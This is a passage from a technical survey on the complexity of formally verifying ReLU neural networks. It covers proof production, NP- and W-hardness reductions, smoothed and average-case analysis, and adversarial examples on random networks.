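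Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, used it to make the verifier Marabou produce proofs. Marabou solves linear programs and splits on ReLUs, and its proof is a copy of its search tree with a list of multipliers, called a proof vector, at each leaf. Some steps need an extra rule. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, and the proof records this as a lemma.

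Proofs are meant to remove the need to trust verifiers, which are large programs with bugs and use rounded arithmetic. Isac and colleagues ran a proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries and got 113 "holds" answers. The proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves, but an SMT solver with exact arithmetic confirmed each of them in under 20 seconds, so the answers were right and only the recorded multipliers were wrong. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, though the experiment switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce them.

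Thirteen thousand leaves is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but the proofs are still large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that ACAS Xu proofs contained about 302,000 vectors on average, counting those for lemmas as well as leaves. They shrank the proofs by tracing back from each leaf to find the lemmas its contradiction used, and deleting the rest. They also deleted lemmas that were used if the contradiction still held without them, even if it was weaker.

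| Benchmark | Proof vectors, original | Proof vectors, minimised | Checking time, original (s) | Checking time, minimised (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| MaxLeaky (max-pooling, leaky ReLU) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Cora (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 |
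| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These are averages over queries that every version of the tool finished, so they probably leave out the largest proofs. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures, but 29 queries then hit the five-hour limit. On the Cora network, which has seven layers of 250 ReLUs, the original proofs took longer to check (1,633 seconds) than to produce (1,278 seconds).

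Minimisation removes a large share of each proof, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of vectors still grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The checker also needs scrutiny, since Marabou's original one is part of Marabou itself, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). *PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that writes proofs in a standard SMT format. It counts only a handful of proof-producing verifiers and one formally verified checker, which handles only small networks.

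### Approximate answers

Besides checking whether a label is stable within a given radius, one can look for the smallest change to the input that flips it. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that even approximating the size of this change is hard in the worst case. If r₀ is its size in ℓ₁ distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs) and a verifier certifies a radius r ≤ r₀, the approximation ratio is r₀/r. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, 0.99 ln n is about 9.

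The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest cover of n elements within a factor of 0.99 ln n.

Weng and colleagues give the network one input uⱼ for each of the d sets, starting at 0. With δ = 1/d, the network computes

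tⱼ = −ReLU(δ − uⱼ) + ReLU(uⱼ − 1 + δ),

which is positive only if uⱼ is above 1 − 1/d. Raising an input that far means choosing that set. For each element, the network takes the largest tⱼ among the sets that contain it. The output is the smallest of these values over all elements, so it is positive only if the chosen sets cover everything.

In one example, the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. At the starting point the output is −1/3. Raising the first and third inputs to 0.7 makes their t values about 0.03. Every element now belongs to a chosen set, so the output is about 0.03 and the label flips. The total distance is 1.4. The lower limit on the distance for this route is 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, and no other route is shorter.

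In general, r₀ is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximates r₀ well would approximate set cover equally well. Under ETH, even some algorithms that take more than polynomial time can't approximate either one well.

The constant 0.99 comes from counting one node per element, but the network also needs ReLUs for the sets and for computing the maxima and minima. If all the ReLUs are counted, the factor is still a constant times the logarithm, but the constant may be smaller.

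The construction also depends on the ℓ₁ distance. In a box, all the inputs can be raised as far as any one of them, so the size of the cover no longer matters. But boxes are worse, as a small change to the earlier 3-SAT network shows. In that network, class A has the constant score n/2 − 1/2, where n is now the number of variables. Class B's score reaches n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and is at most n/2 − 1 otherwise. The change uses ReLUs to clip each input to the range from 0 to 1, adds a new input z that starts at 0, and adds ReLU(z − M) to class B's score for some large M.

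If the formula is satisfiable, changing the inputs by 1/2 can flip the label. If it isn't, the label doesn't flip until z reaches M + 1/2. When M is a million, an algorithm that approximates the smallest change that flips the label within a factor of a million would distinguish these cases and so decide 3-SAT. The same argument works for any fixed factor.

Nobody trains networks like these, and a certified radius can be useful without a guaranteed approximation ratio. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues' fast methods certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values that Reluplex found, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. Users of such a method know that no change smaller than the certified radius flips the label, but on a network too large for an exact solver, they have no guaranteed limit on how much larger the exact radius is.

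## Does the problem become easy for few inputs, few layers or simple weights?

The reduction from 3-SAT gives the network one input per variable, so its hard queries have many inputs. Real networks can have very few, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Limiting the number of layers alone doesn't help, because the 3-SAT network already has a single hidden layer. Limiting both inputs and layers does help, but not enough to explain why solvers are fast.

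### Counting linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs, these points form a line, and with d inputs they form a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight activation patterns of three neurons cannot occur.

In general, n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

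C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, point out that for fixed d this grows only like nᵈ/d!. For 50 neurons and five inputs it is 2,369,936, compared with about 10¹⁵ activation patterns.

Inside each of these regions, the first layer computes an affine function, so each neuron in the second layer again switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane. The second layer therefore cuts each region into O(nᵈ) pieces, and every further layer multiplies the bound by the same factor. So a network with ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each has O(n^((ℓ−1)d)) linear regions.

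*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer. For each region, it stores the defining inequalities and the affine function the network computes there. At the next layer, it lists the pieces the new hyperplanes create and uses linear programs to discard the empty or flat ones. Finally, it solves one linear program per region for each output constraint. The total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the query size, so it is polynomial when d and ℓ are both fixed.

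An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far below the roughly 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Using the exact count for each layer instead of 50⁵ lowers the bound to 2,369,936⁶, about 2 × 10³⁸. Even at a billion per second, solving that many linear programs would take about 6 × 10²¹ years.

Solvers settle many of these queries in seconds, so the bound can't explain their speed. The network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows, and the query's input box may cover only some of them.

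### Does the exponent have to grow with the number of inputs?

In the bound n^((ℓ−1)d), the exponent of n grows with d. For a network shaped like ACAS Xu, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 2³⁰, about a billion. A fixed-parameter tractable problem avoids this because some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on the parameter k. Trying every activation pattern is such an algorithm if k is the number of unstable ReLUs.

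Having few inputs can also make it easier to decide a related property, injectivity. A ReLU layer is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) studied this property in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. A layer fails to be injective exactly when, in some region of the input space, the weight vectors of the neurons that are on don't span all d input dimensions.

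Their algorithm searches for such a region by switching on one neuron at a time. By Helly's theorem, a classical result in geometry, it never has to consider more than d + 1 candidates at each step. Each choice adds one dimension, so no branch is longer than d. The search tree therefore has at most (d + 1)ᵈ nodes, which is 7,776 for five inputs, however wide the layer is.

The same work left open whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable in d, and several of the researchers posed this as an open problem in 2025. Froese, Grillo and colleagues have since shown that, under standard assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even with a single hidden layer.

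### The W-hierarchy

Those assumptions concern a sequence of problem classes called the W-hierarchy. Its model problem is to decide whether a Boolean circuit with n switches outputs "true" for some choice of exactly k switches to turn on. Trying all choices takes roughly nᵏ steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that keeps k out of the exponent of n.

The class W[t] contains the problems that translate into this one when it is restricted to circuits that have bounded depth and at most t large gates (gates with three or more inputs) on any path from a switch to the output. The translation may increase the parameter, but the new parameter may depend only on the old one. The fixed-parameter tractable problems lie inside W[1], and each W[t] lies inside W[t+1]. Most researchers believe that each of these classes contains problems that the one before it does not.

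A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] translates into it in this way. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in W[1], including the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. ETH implies that no algorithm solves the clique problem in time ρ(k) · n^(o(k)) for any function ρ, so the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to k.

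Froese and colleagues prove that, for every ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network with a single output y can produce y > 0 is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d. This is the same as deciding whether the network violates the property y ≤ 0 when every input is allowed.

### Turning a clique into a counterexample

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network gets one input per colour, so d = k. The value of each input selects one node out of many, whereas each input in the 3-SAT network stores one bit.

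Each node gets a positive whole number as its label. The labels form a Sidon set, a set in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. An edge can therefore be recognised from the sum of its two labels. The network then adds up two kinds of spikes, each built from three ReLUs:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input rises to 1 at the label of every node of the colour and is 0 at distances of 1/8 or more from all of them.
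- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs rises to 1 at the label sum of every edge between those colours and is 0 at distances of 1/4 or more.

Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the green nodes 13 and 21. The edges are 2–4, 2–13, 4–13, 1–8 and 8–21, and their endpoints sum to 6, 15, 17, 9 and 29.

| Input (red, blue, green) | Node spikes | Edge spikes | Total |
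|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 13) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 8, 21) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (1.5, 4.5, 13) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first input is a clique and reaches the highest possible total, k + k(k − 1)/2 = 6. The second lacks the edge 1–21. The third shows why the network needs the node spikes. Neither 1.5 nor 4.5 is a label, but they add up to 6, the same sum as the edge 2–4.

If no clique exists, the total never exceeds 5. No term can exceed 1, so a total above 5 would require all six terms to be positive. Each input would then lie within 1/8 of a label, and each sum of two inputs within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. At such a point, an edge spike is positive only if the two nodes share an edge, so the three nodes would form a clique. Subtracting 5 from the output gives a network whose maximum is 1 if a clique exists and at most 0 otherwise.

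An algorithm that approximated the maximum within any multiplicative factor would have to tell these two cases apart, so approximation is just as hard in d. With one hidden layer, even an approximation with additive error below 1/2 would be enough to find cliques.

For deeper networks the proof is simpler, because layers can evaluate logical formulas. Each of the k inputs holds the index of a variable to set to true, and the first hidden layer converts these indices into signals between 0 and 1. Each later layer computes one level of "or" or "and". An "or" is the sum of its signals, capped at 1. An "and" of m signals is their sum minus (m − 1), or 0 if that is negative. Each extra layer can handle one more level of the formula, so the problem becomes hard for higher classes of the W-hierarchy as ℓ grows.

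### One input and many layers

With one input and one hidden layer, n neurons divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, so a query can be answered by solving one small linear program per interval. But Froese and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is unlimited, deciding positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. When parameterized by the number of layers, ℓ, the problem is W[t]-hard for every t.

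The construction packs all k indices into one number, as digits. Suppose that a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and three of them must be true. The input 407 then selects variables 4, 0 and 7. The first hidden layer compares the input with 100, 200 and so on up to 900, using two ReLUs for each comparison:

ReLU(2(x − t + 1/2)) − ReLU(2(x − t)),

which is 0 if x ≤ t − 1/2 and 1 if x ≥ t. Four of the nine thresholds are passed, so the first digit is 4. The network subtracts 400, and the next layer finds the second digit in the same way. After k hidden layers it has all k digits and passes them to the formula-evaluating network. An input between two whole numbers may produce values that aren't digits, but this can't create a false counterexample. If the formula has no solution, the second network is never positive, whatever values it receives.

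Froese and colleagues also show that, under ETH, no algorithm decides positivity in time ρ(ℓ, d) · S^(o((ℓ+d)²)), where S is the size of the query. In that sense enumeration is close to the best possible. Separate lower bounds for d and for ℓ would not show this, because they would still allow an algorithm whose exponent is about ℓ + d, far less than enumeration's (ℓ − 1)d when both are large. They get the stronger bound by spreading the k digits over about √k inputs, which takes about √k layers.

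The ETH bound doesn't rule out reducing the exponent by a constant factor, and Froese and colleagues ask whether time n^(cd) with c below 1 is possible. For an ACAS Xu network, an exponent of 3 instead of 30 would mean 125,000 cases instead of 10⁵¹.

### Narrow networks

The digit construction has one input, but its layers contain at least two neurons for each threshold. *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a 2026 preprint, shows that four neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness, even if the allowed inputs form a box. Such a network has at most 16 activation patterns per layer, so the total number of patterns can grow exponentially only with depth.

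The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores the tape as the base-4 digits of a number, using the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit.

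Almost every point in the box has invalid digits and so describes no tape. The network can't convert these points into valid ones, because a continuous map from a box into the set of valid numbers has to be constant. Instead, it uses the fourth coordinate to detect them. This coordinate starts at 0, rises as soon as the simulated machine reads an invalid digit, and never falls. The query can then exclude every input that makes it positive.

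The same four-neuron block can be applied repeatedly, like a controller at every time step. Deciding whether some starting point reaches a bad state within T steps is NP-complete if T is written as T tally marks. If T is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXP, the version of NP that allows evidence of exponential length. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

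### Simple weights and uncertain weights

Verification remains NP-hard with only three weight values, because the 3-SAT reduction still works. Small, sparse weights don't make the problem easy for few inputs either. In the clique network, each hidden neuron has one or two inputs with weights of 4, 8 or 16, and the largest biases grow only polynomially with the size of the graph.

Verification is harder when the weights are uncertain. Bits can flip in the memory that stores them, and analog chips reproduce each weight only approximately. The preprint *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies queries in which each weight may lie anywhere in a given interval. A counterexample then consists of an input and a choice of weights.

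When the weights are uncertain, finding a counterexample is ∃R-complete, even if the network contains no ReLUs and every neuron outputs its weighted sum. The class ∃R contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes NP, and most researchers think it is larger. If the weights are fixed, a single linear program solves the problem for a network without ReLUs. Uncertain weights make the problem harder because the network multiplies weights by neuron values, and both are unknown.

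For example, a network's only input is fixed at 1, and two uncertain weights feed the neurons v₁ and v₂, so that each neuron equals its weight. A third weight q is used on two connections, from the input to a neuron o and from v₁ to a neuron m, so o = q and m = q·v₁. The output is unsafe if o = v₂, m = 1 and 2v₁ = v₂. These conditions give v₁·v₂ = 1 and therefore 2v₁² = 1, so the only positive solution is v₁ = 1/√2, about 0.707.

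This weight has infinitely many digits, so the earlier guarantee of a polynomial-length counterexample no longer holds. Wurm encodes large systems of such sums and products, and the problem stays hard if the intervals shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. For ReLU networks, proving that the property holds for every choice of weights is complete for the complementary class ∀R.

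Current complete verifiers can't handle uncertain weights by treating them as extra variables in a mixed-integer linear program, because the constraints would contain products of unknowns. No polynomial-size mixed-integer linear encoding would work for all such queries unless ∃R = NP. The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as in the convolutional layers of image networks. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is if every weight appears only once, or if only one weight is uncertain.

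### Structures that make verification easier

Some architectures keep the number of regions small by design. A two-level lattice network computes N affine functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. For example,

y = max(min(x, 2 − x), min(x − 3, 5 − x))

has two peaks, at x = 1 and x = 4. The output can change from one affine function to another only where two of them are equal, which here happens at x = 1, 2.5 and 4. On the four intervals between these points, y equals x, 2 − x, x − 3 and 5 − x in turn, so four linear programs settle any query with one linear constraint on y.

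With d inputs, pairs of the N functions are equal on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, which divide the input space into a number of regions that grows roughly like N²ᵈ for fixed d. Ferlez and Shoukry use this to verify lattice networks in time polynomial in N and M when the number of inputs and the constraints are fixed. Computing minima and maxima of many numbers with ReLUs requires additional layers, but the exponent depends only on d.

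However, a lattice network must represent each distinct affine function in its output separately. Some deep networks have exponentially many of these functions relative to their number of neurons, so a lattice network that computes the same function would be exponentially larger. Verifying it could take as long as verifying the original. Lattice networks can also represent the 3-SAT networks, so verifying them is still NP-hard if the number of inputs may grow.

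Input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, are another example. For these networks, Froese and colleagues compute in polynomial time the most the output can change per unit of ℓ₁ distance between inputs. Computing this for general ReLU networks is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

Both examples restrict the architecture before training. Froese and colleagues write that ensuring an ordinary trained network has few linear regions that are easy to list would require very specific assumptions about its structure. They find it unclear which assumptions would be natural and whether networks trained on real-world data satisfy them.

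## Is verification still hard when the weights are random or slightly perturbed?

Users care more about typical queries than about networks built to encode a formula or a graph, but "typical" can mean several things. In average-case analysis, the weights are random, like those of a network before training. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst possible weights, and random noise then changes each one slightly. The weights can also come from training. This case matters most in practice, and theorists have proved the least about it.

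### Why noise rescued the simplex method

The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the set of allowed points until it reaches the best one. On practical problems, the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to problem size. But since 1972 researchers have constructed linear programs on which common versions of the method take exponentially many moves.

Spielman and Teng (2001) reconciled these facts in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. They proved that after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the numbers in any linear program, a simplex method solves it in expected time polynomial in the program's size and 1/σ. Most programs close to a slow one can therefore be solved quickly. The original bound for d variables and n constraints was σ⁻³⁰ · d⁵⁵ · n⁸⁶, up to a constant factor, which is far too large to predict real running times. Bach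 and Huiberts (2025) lowered it to about σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) moves in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* and showed that the dependence on σ is nearly the best possible.

Hard verification queries might be just as isolated. In the 3-SAT network, the two ReLUs of each pair switch at exactly the same point and rise at exactly the same rate, so inputs of 0 and 1 produce the same score. Noise breaks this symmetry and perhaps also makes the query easy.

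The smoothed analysis of the simplex method may not carry over to verification. Linear programming is in P, so noise only had to speed up a slow algorithm for an easy problem. Results for discrete problems are mixed. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012) cites a theorem by Beier and Vöcking that an optimisation problem with 0/1 variables has smoothed polynomial complexity exactly when a randomised algorithm solves it in pseudo-polynomial time. Pseudo-polynomial means polynomial in the size of the numbers instead of their number of digits.

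Small random noise makes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit, easier to solve. Its hard instances need numbers with many digits, and after noise is added, the first few digits usually determine the best packing. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2, and *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) proves that noise does not make problems of this kind easier. Verification resembles the travelling salesman problem because it is NP-hard even when the weights take only three values.

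Smoothed analysis is also disputed as an explanation of why the simplex method is fast in practice. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, whereas the noise makes all of them non-zero. If noise is added only to the non-zero entries, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on a classic bad example under one well-known rule for choosing the next corner.

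### How much noise the 3-SAT network tolerates

For a formula with n variables, the largest output of the 3-SAT network is n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at most n/2 − 1 if it isn't. With the threshold halfway between these values, noise can change the answer only by shifting the output by at least 1/2 somewhere in the box.

Each of the 2n variable neurons has an input weight, a bias and an output weight. Each of the m clause neurons has three input weights, a bias and an output weight. The network therefore has 6n + 5m parameters, plus the output bias. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, no neuron outputs more than 1, and the output weights are 1 or −1, so changing one parameter by a small δ moves the output by at most about δ. Gaussian noise has an average absolute value of 0.8σ, so adding it to every parameter moves the output by an average of at most about 0.8σ(6n + 5m).

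With 100 variables and 400 clauses, this is about 2,080σ, which is below 1/2 if σ is below 0.00024. For a formula ten times as large, the threshold for σ is a tenth of that.

Even this shrinking noise rules out a guarantee like Spielman and Teng's smoothed polynomial time, which lets the running time grow polynomially with 1/σ. If σ = 1/(10n), where n is the number of parameters, then 1/σ is polynomial in the size of the network, and the noise almost never changes the answer. A verifier with that guarantee would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

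The argument fails for larger σ, but that doesn't make the query easy. It fails in the unsatisfiable case, where the noise must not create a counterexample anywhere in the box, because the noise terms may add up at some input. At a single satisfying input they mostly cancel, so with 2,600 parameters the output there typically moves by at most about 51σ.

### Hardness at a fixed noise level

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a July 2026 technical report by Mojtaba Soltanalian, proves hardness for noise that does not shrink as the network grows. Its noise model adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, rounds each result to B binary places so that an exact verifier can read it, and clips it to [−2, 2]. The input box and threshold are unchanged.

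The theorem sets σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. If a verifier is always right and, for every starting network, runs in expected time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ, then NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP equals P, so this would surprise them about as much as P = NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each ReLU reads at most three inputs and every original weight lies between −1 and 1.

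The proof needs a gap that grows with the formula. By a theorem of Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r, Soltanalian's network adds

(2/3)·[ReLU(p − 1/2) + ReLU(q − 1/2) + ReLU(r − 1/2)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − 1/3).

If t literals are true, the first part is t/3. The last ReLU subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 and a false one adds 0. A rounding argument like the earlier one shows that inputs between 0 and 1 can't give a larger output than the best truth assignment. So the maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m in the other case.

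A threshold in the middle leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. Soltanalian bounds the combined influence of all the parameters by 23m, so noise at σ = 2⁻¹¹ shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The margin and the shift both grow in proportion to m, and a sum of many independent terms is rarely far from its average, so the probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). For the smallest formulas in the proof (m = 64), this is below 0.04%.

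By the same count, the argument fails at about σ = 0.0009, but the answer itself may stay the same under more noise. Soltanalian tested networks made of independent copies of a small block with 32 ReLUs. At σ = 0.042, 69.5% of the answers stayed the same with one block and 99.1% with 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, adding blocks no longer moved the rate toward 100%.

He also compared networks in which every block contributes to the gap with networks in which only one does. As the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128, the noise level at which his bound guaranteed half the answers fell only from 0.00115 to 0.00113 when every block contributed. When only one block contributed, it fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085, in line with the rough calculation for a constant gap.

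The noise affects only existing connections. If missing connections received noise too, each ReLU would have a noisy weight for every input, instead of at most three noisy weights. The same argument, which counts influences, would then work only for noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

The report's sole author states that he used language models substantially to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text. It is a technical report rather than a journal article, but its central inequalities are short enough to check by hand. Wurm cites it as showing that verification remains hard in the worst case under generic noise. The noise changes the weights only once, before the verifier starts, so a counterexample is still just an input, unlike in Wurm's setting, where the weights are uncertain.

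According to the theorem, verification is hard in the neighbourhoods of some starting networks. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict running times on trained networks or rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, few unstable neurons or large margins from training.

### Random networks are easy to attack

Suppose the weights are independent Gaussian numbers instead of being chosen by an adversary. A linear function w · x illustrates what to expect. A random direction w in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to x, so the output is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. A step of length ‖x‖/√d against w is then enough to change the output's sign. With 784 inputs, that step is 1/28 of the length of x.

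*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves the same for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough for networks with one hidden layer, if that layer is somewhat wider than d but not exponentially wide. A single direction even works for every input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends such results beyond ReLU.

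Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers have adversarial examples, provided the layer widths are polynomial in one another. These networks are vulnerable because they are almost linear in a large ball around the input. The theorem is about very wide networks, since the proof assumes that the narrowest layer is wider than (C log m)^k, where m is the width of the widest layer, C is a constant and k is at least 240. If the number of layers instead grows polynomially with the input dimension d, a random network is nearly constant, and its sign can't flip.

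Large-radius robustness queries on random networks are therefore mostly violated, and a gradient attack quickly finds counterexamples. These theorems use Euclidean distance, but in practice they carry over to boxes. A gradient step spreads over all the inputs, so a step of length 1 changes each of 784 inputs by about 0.04 and fits in a fairly small box.

### Radii in between

Below the distance at which the sign flips, the property holds, but a verifier still has to prove it. A rough calculation suggests that the proof is difficult even though the network is almost linear.

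The example here is a random network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and output weights of ±1/100. The input is scaled so that each neuron's weighted sum is approximately standard normal. The output and the length of its gradient are then both typically about 0.7, so the output's sign flips at a distance of about 1. In a ball of radius r, each weighted sum can move by about r in either direction, so a neuron is unstable if its sum is between −r and r. The last column below gives the error at the centre of the ball alone that comes from bounding the unstable ReLUs above by straight lines. It counts only the half of the neurons for which these lines loosen the bound.

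| Radius | Unstable neurons | Error at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1,970 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3,830 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6,830 | 9.2 |

Once the radius reaches about 0.27, the error exceeds the typical output of 0.7, so bounding without splitting returns "unknown", although the property usually holds up to a radius of about 1. Branch and bound would begin with more than 2,000 unstable neurons. Each of them switches for some input in the ball, but a step of length 1 in a typical direction changes each neuron's weighted sum by only about 1/√d, so few switch at once and the network is still almost linear.

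A verifier that is never wrong can answer "holds" only after proving the property for the particular weights it is given. Knowing that random networks are almost always nearly linear isn't enough either, because the given network may be an exception.

Better relaxations narrow this range. A semidefinite program is a convex problem that also tracks products of pairs of neuron values, so it can account for neurons sharing inputs. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports a proof that, on random weights, semidefinite bounds are tighter than linear programming bounds by a factor of about the square root of the dimension. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the semidefinite bound is "generally exact" for one hidden layer. The bound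 can't be exact for every such network unless P = NP, because finding counterexamples is NP-hard for these networks.

### Counting the regions of a random network

The worst-case bound on the number of linear regions multiplies from layer to layer, but random networks have far fewer regions on average. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that a random network with d inputs and N ≥ d neurons has, on average, at most (TN)ᵈ/d! activation regions (sets of inputs with the same activation pattern) per unit of volume. The constant T depends on how large the gradients are and how densely the biases cluster, but not directly on the number of layers.

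In the simplest case, a network with one input, a new linear region begins wherever a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. A neuron can create many regions only if its sum crosses zero many times. Random weights rarely make that happen, so each neuron adds only a few regions per unit of length.

Hanin and Rolnick use a heuristic argument to estimate that the whole input space contains about Nᵈ/d! regions. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the dimensions of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with the earlier worst-case bound of 2 × 10³⁸. At one millisecond per linear program, a computer could check them all in about eight months. But the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰ for 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs. The theorem also covers only cubes above a certain size, so it can't be used to estimate the number of regions in a small robustness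 box.

### Is there an average-case hardness theorem?

Nobody appears to have proved that verifying random ReLU networks is hard on average. In the existing reductions, the weights encode a SAT formula, so even random 3-SAT formulas, a standard source of hard instances, produce highly structured networks.

If random networks do give hard queries, those queries may involve larger input sets. The attack results concern changes of sign. If the typical output is about 1 and the property is y ≤ 10, no small step violates it, and the verifier must bound how high the function rises far from the starting point. Bubeck and colleagues write that at distances comparable to ‖x‖ the function "might be very complicated". For some polynomial activation functions, the infinitely wide network is a spin glass, a model from the physics of disordered magnets, but whether ReLU networks of ordinary width behave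 similarly is an open question.

### From random weights to trained ones

Properties of random weights may not hold after training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while networks trained. On two-dimensional slices through the input space of handwritten-digit classifiers, the count began near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons, and changed little. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where having many regions helps. The count started at about 4,600 and rose by only a small factor. This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't approach the worst case, but it covers only one or two dimensions at a time.

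Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to Euclidean norm 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a counterexample within a few units of the original. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in certain natural settings, training a network with one hidden layer produces one that small perturbations can fool, even though robust networks that classify the training data correctly exist. The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest counterexample, but not the time a verifier needs to prove that none is closer.

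## How do verifiers perform on the queries people pose?

Theorems are little help in predicting how long a verifier will take on a trained network, so researchers have to run solvers and time them. The longest record of such timings is for ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

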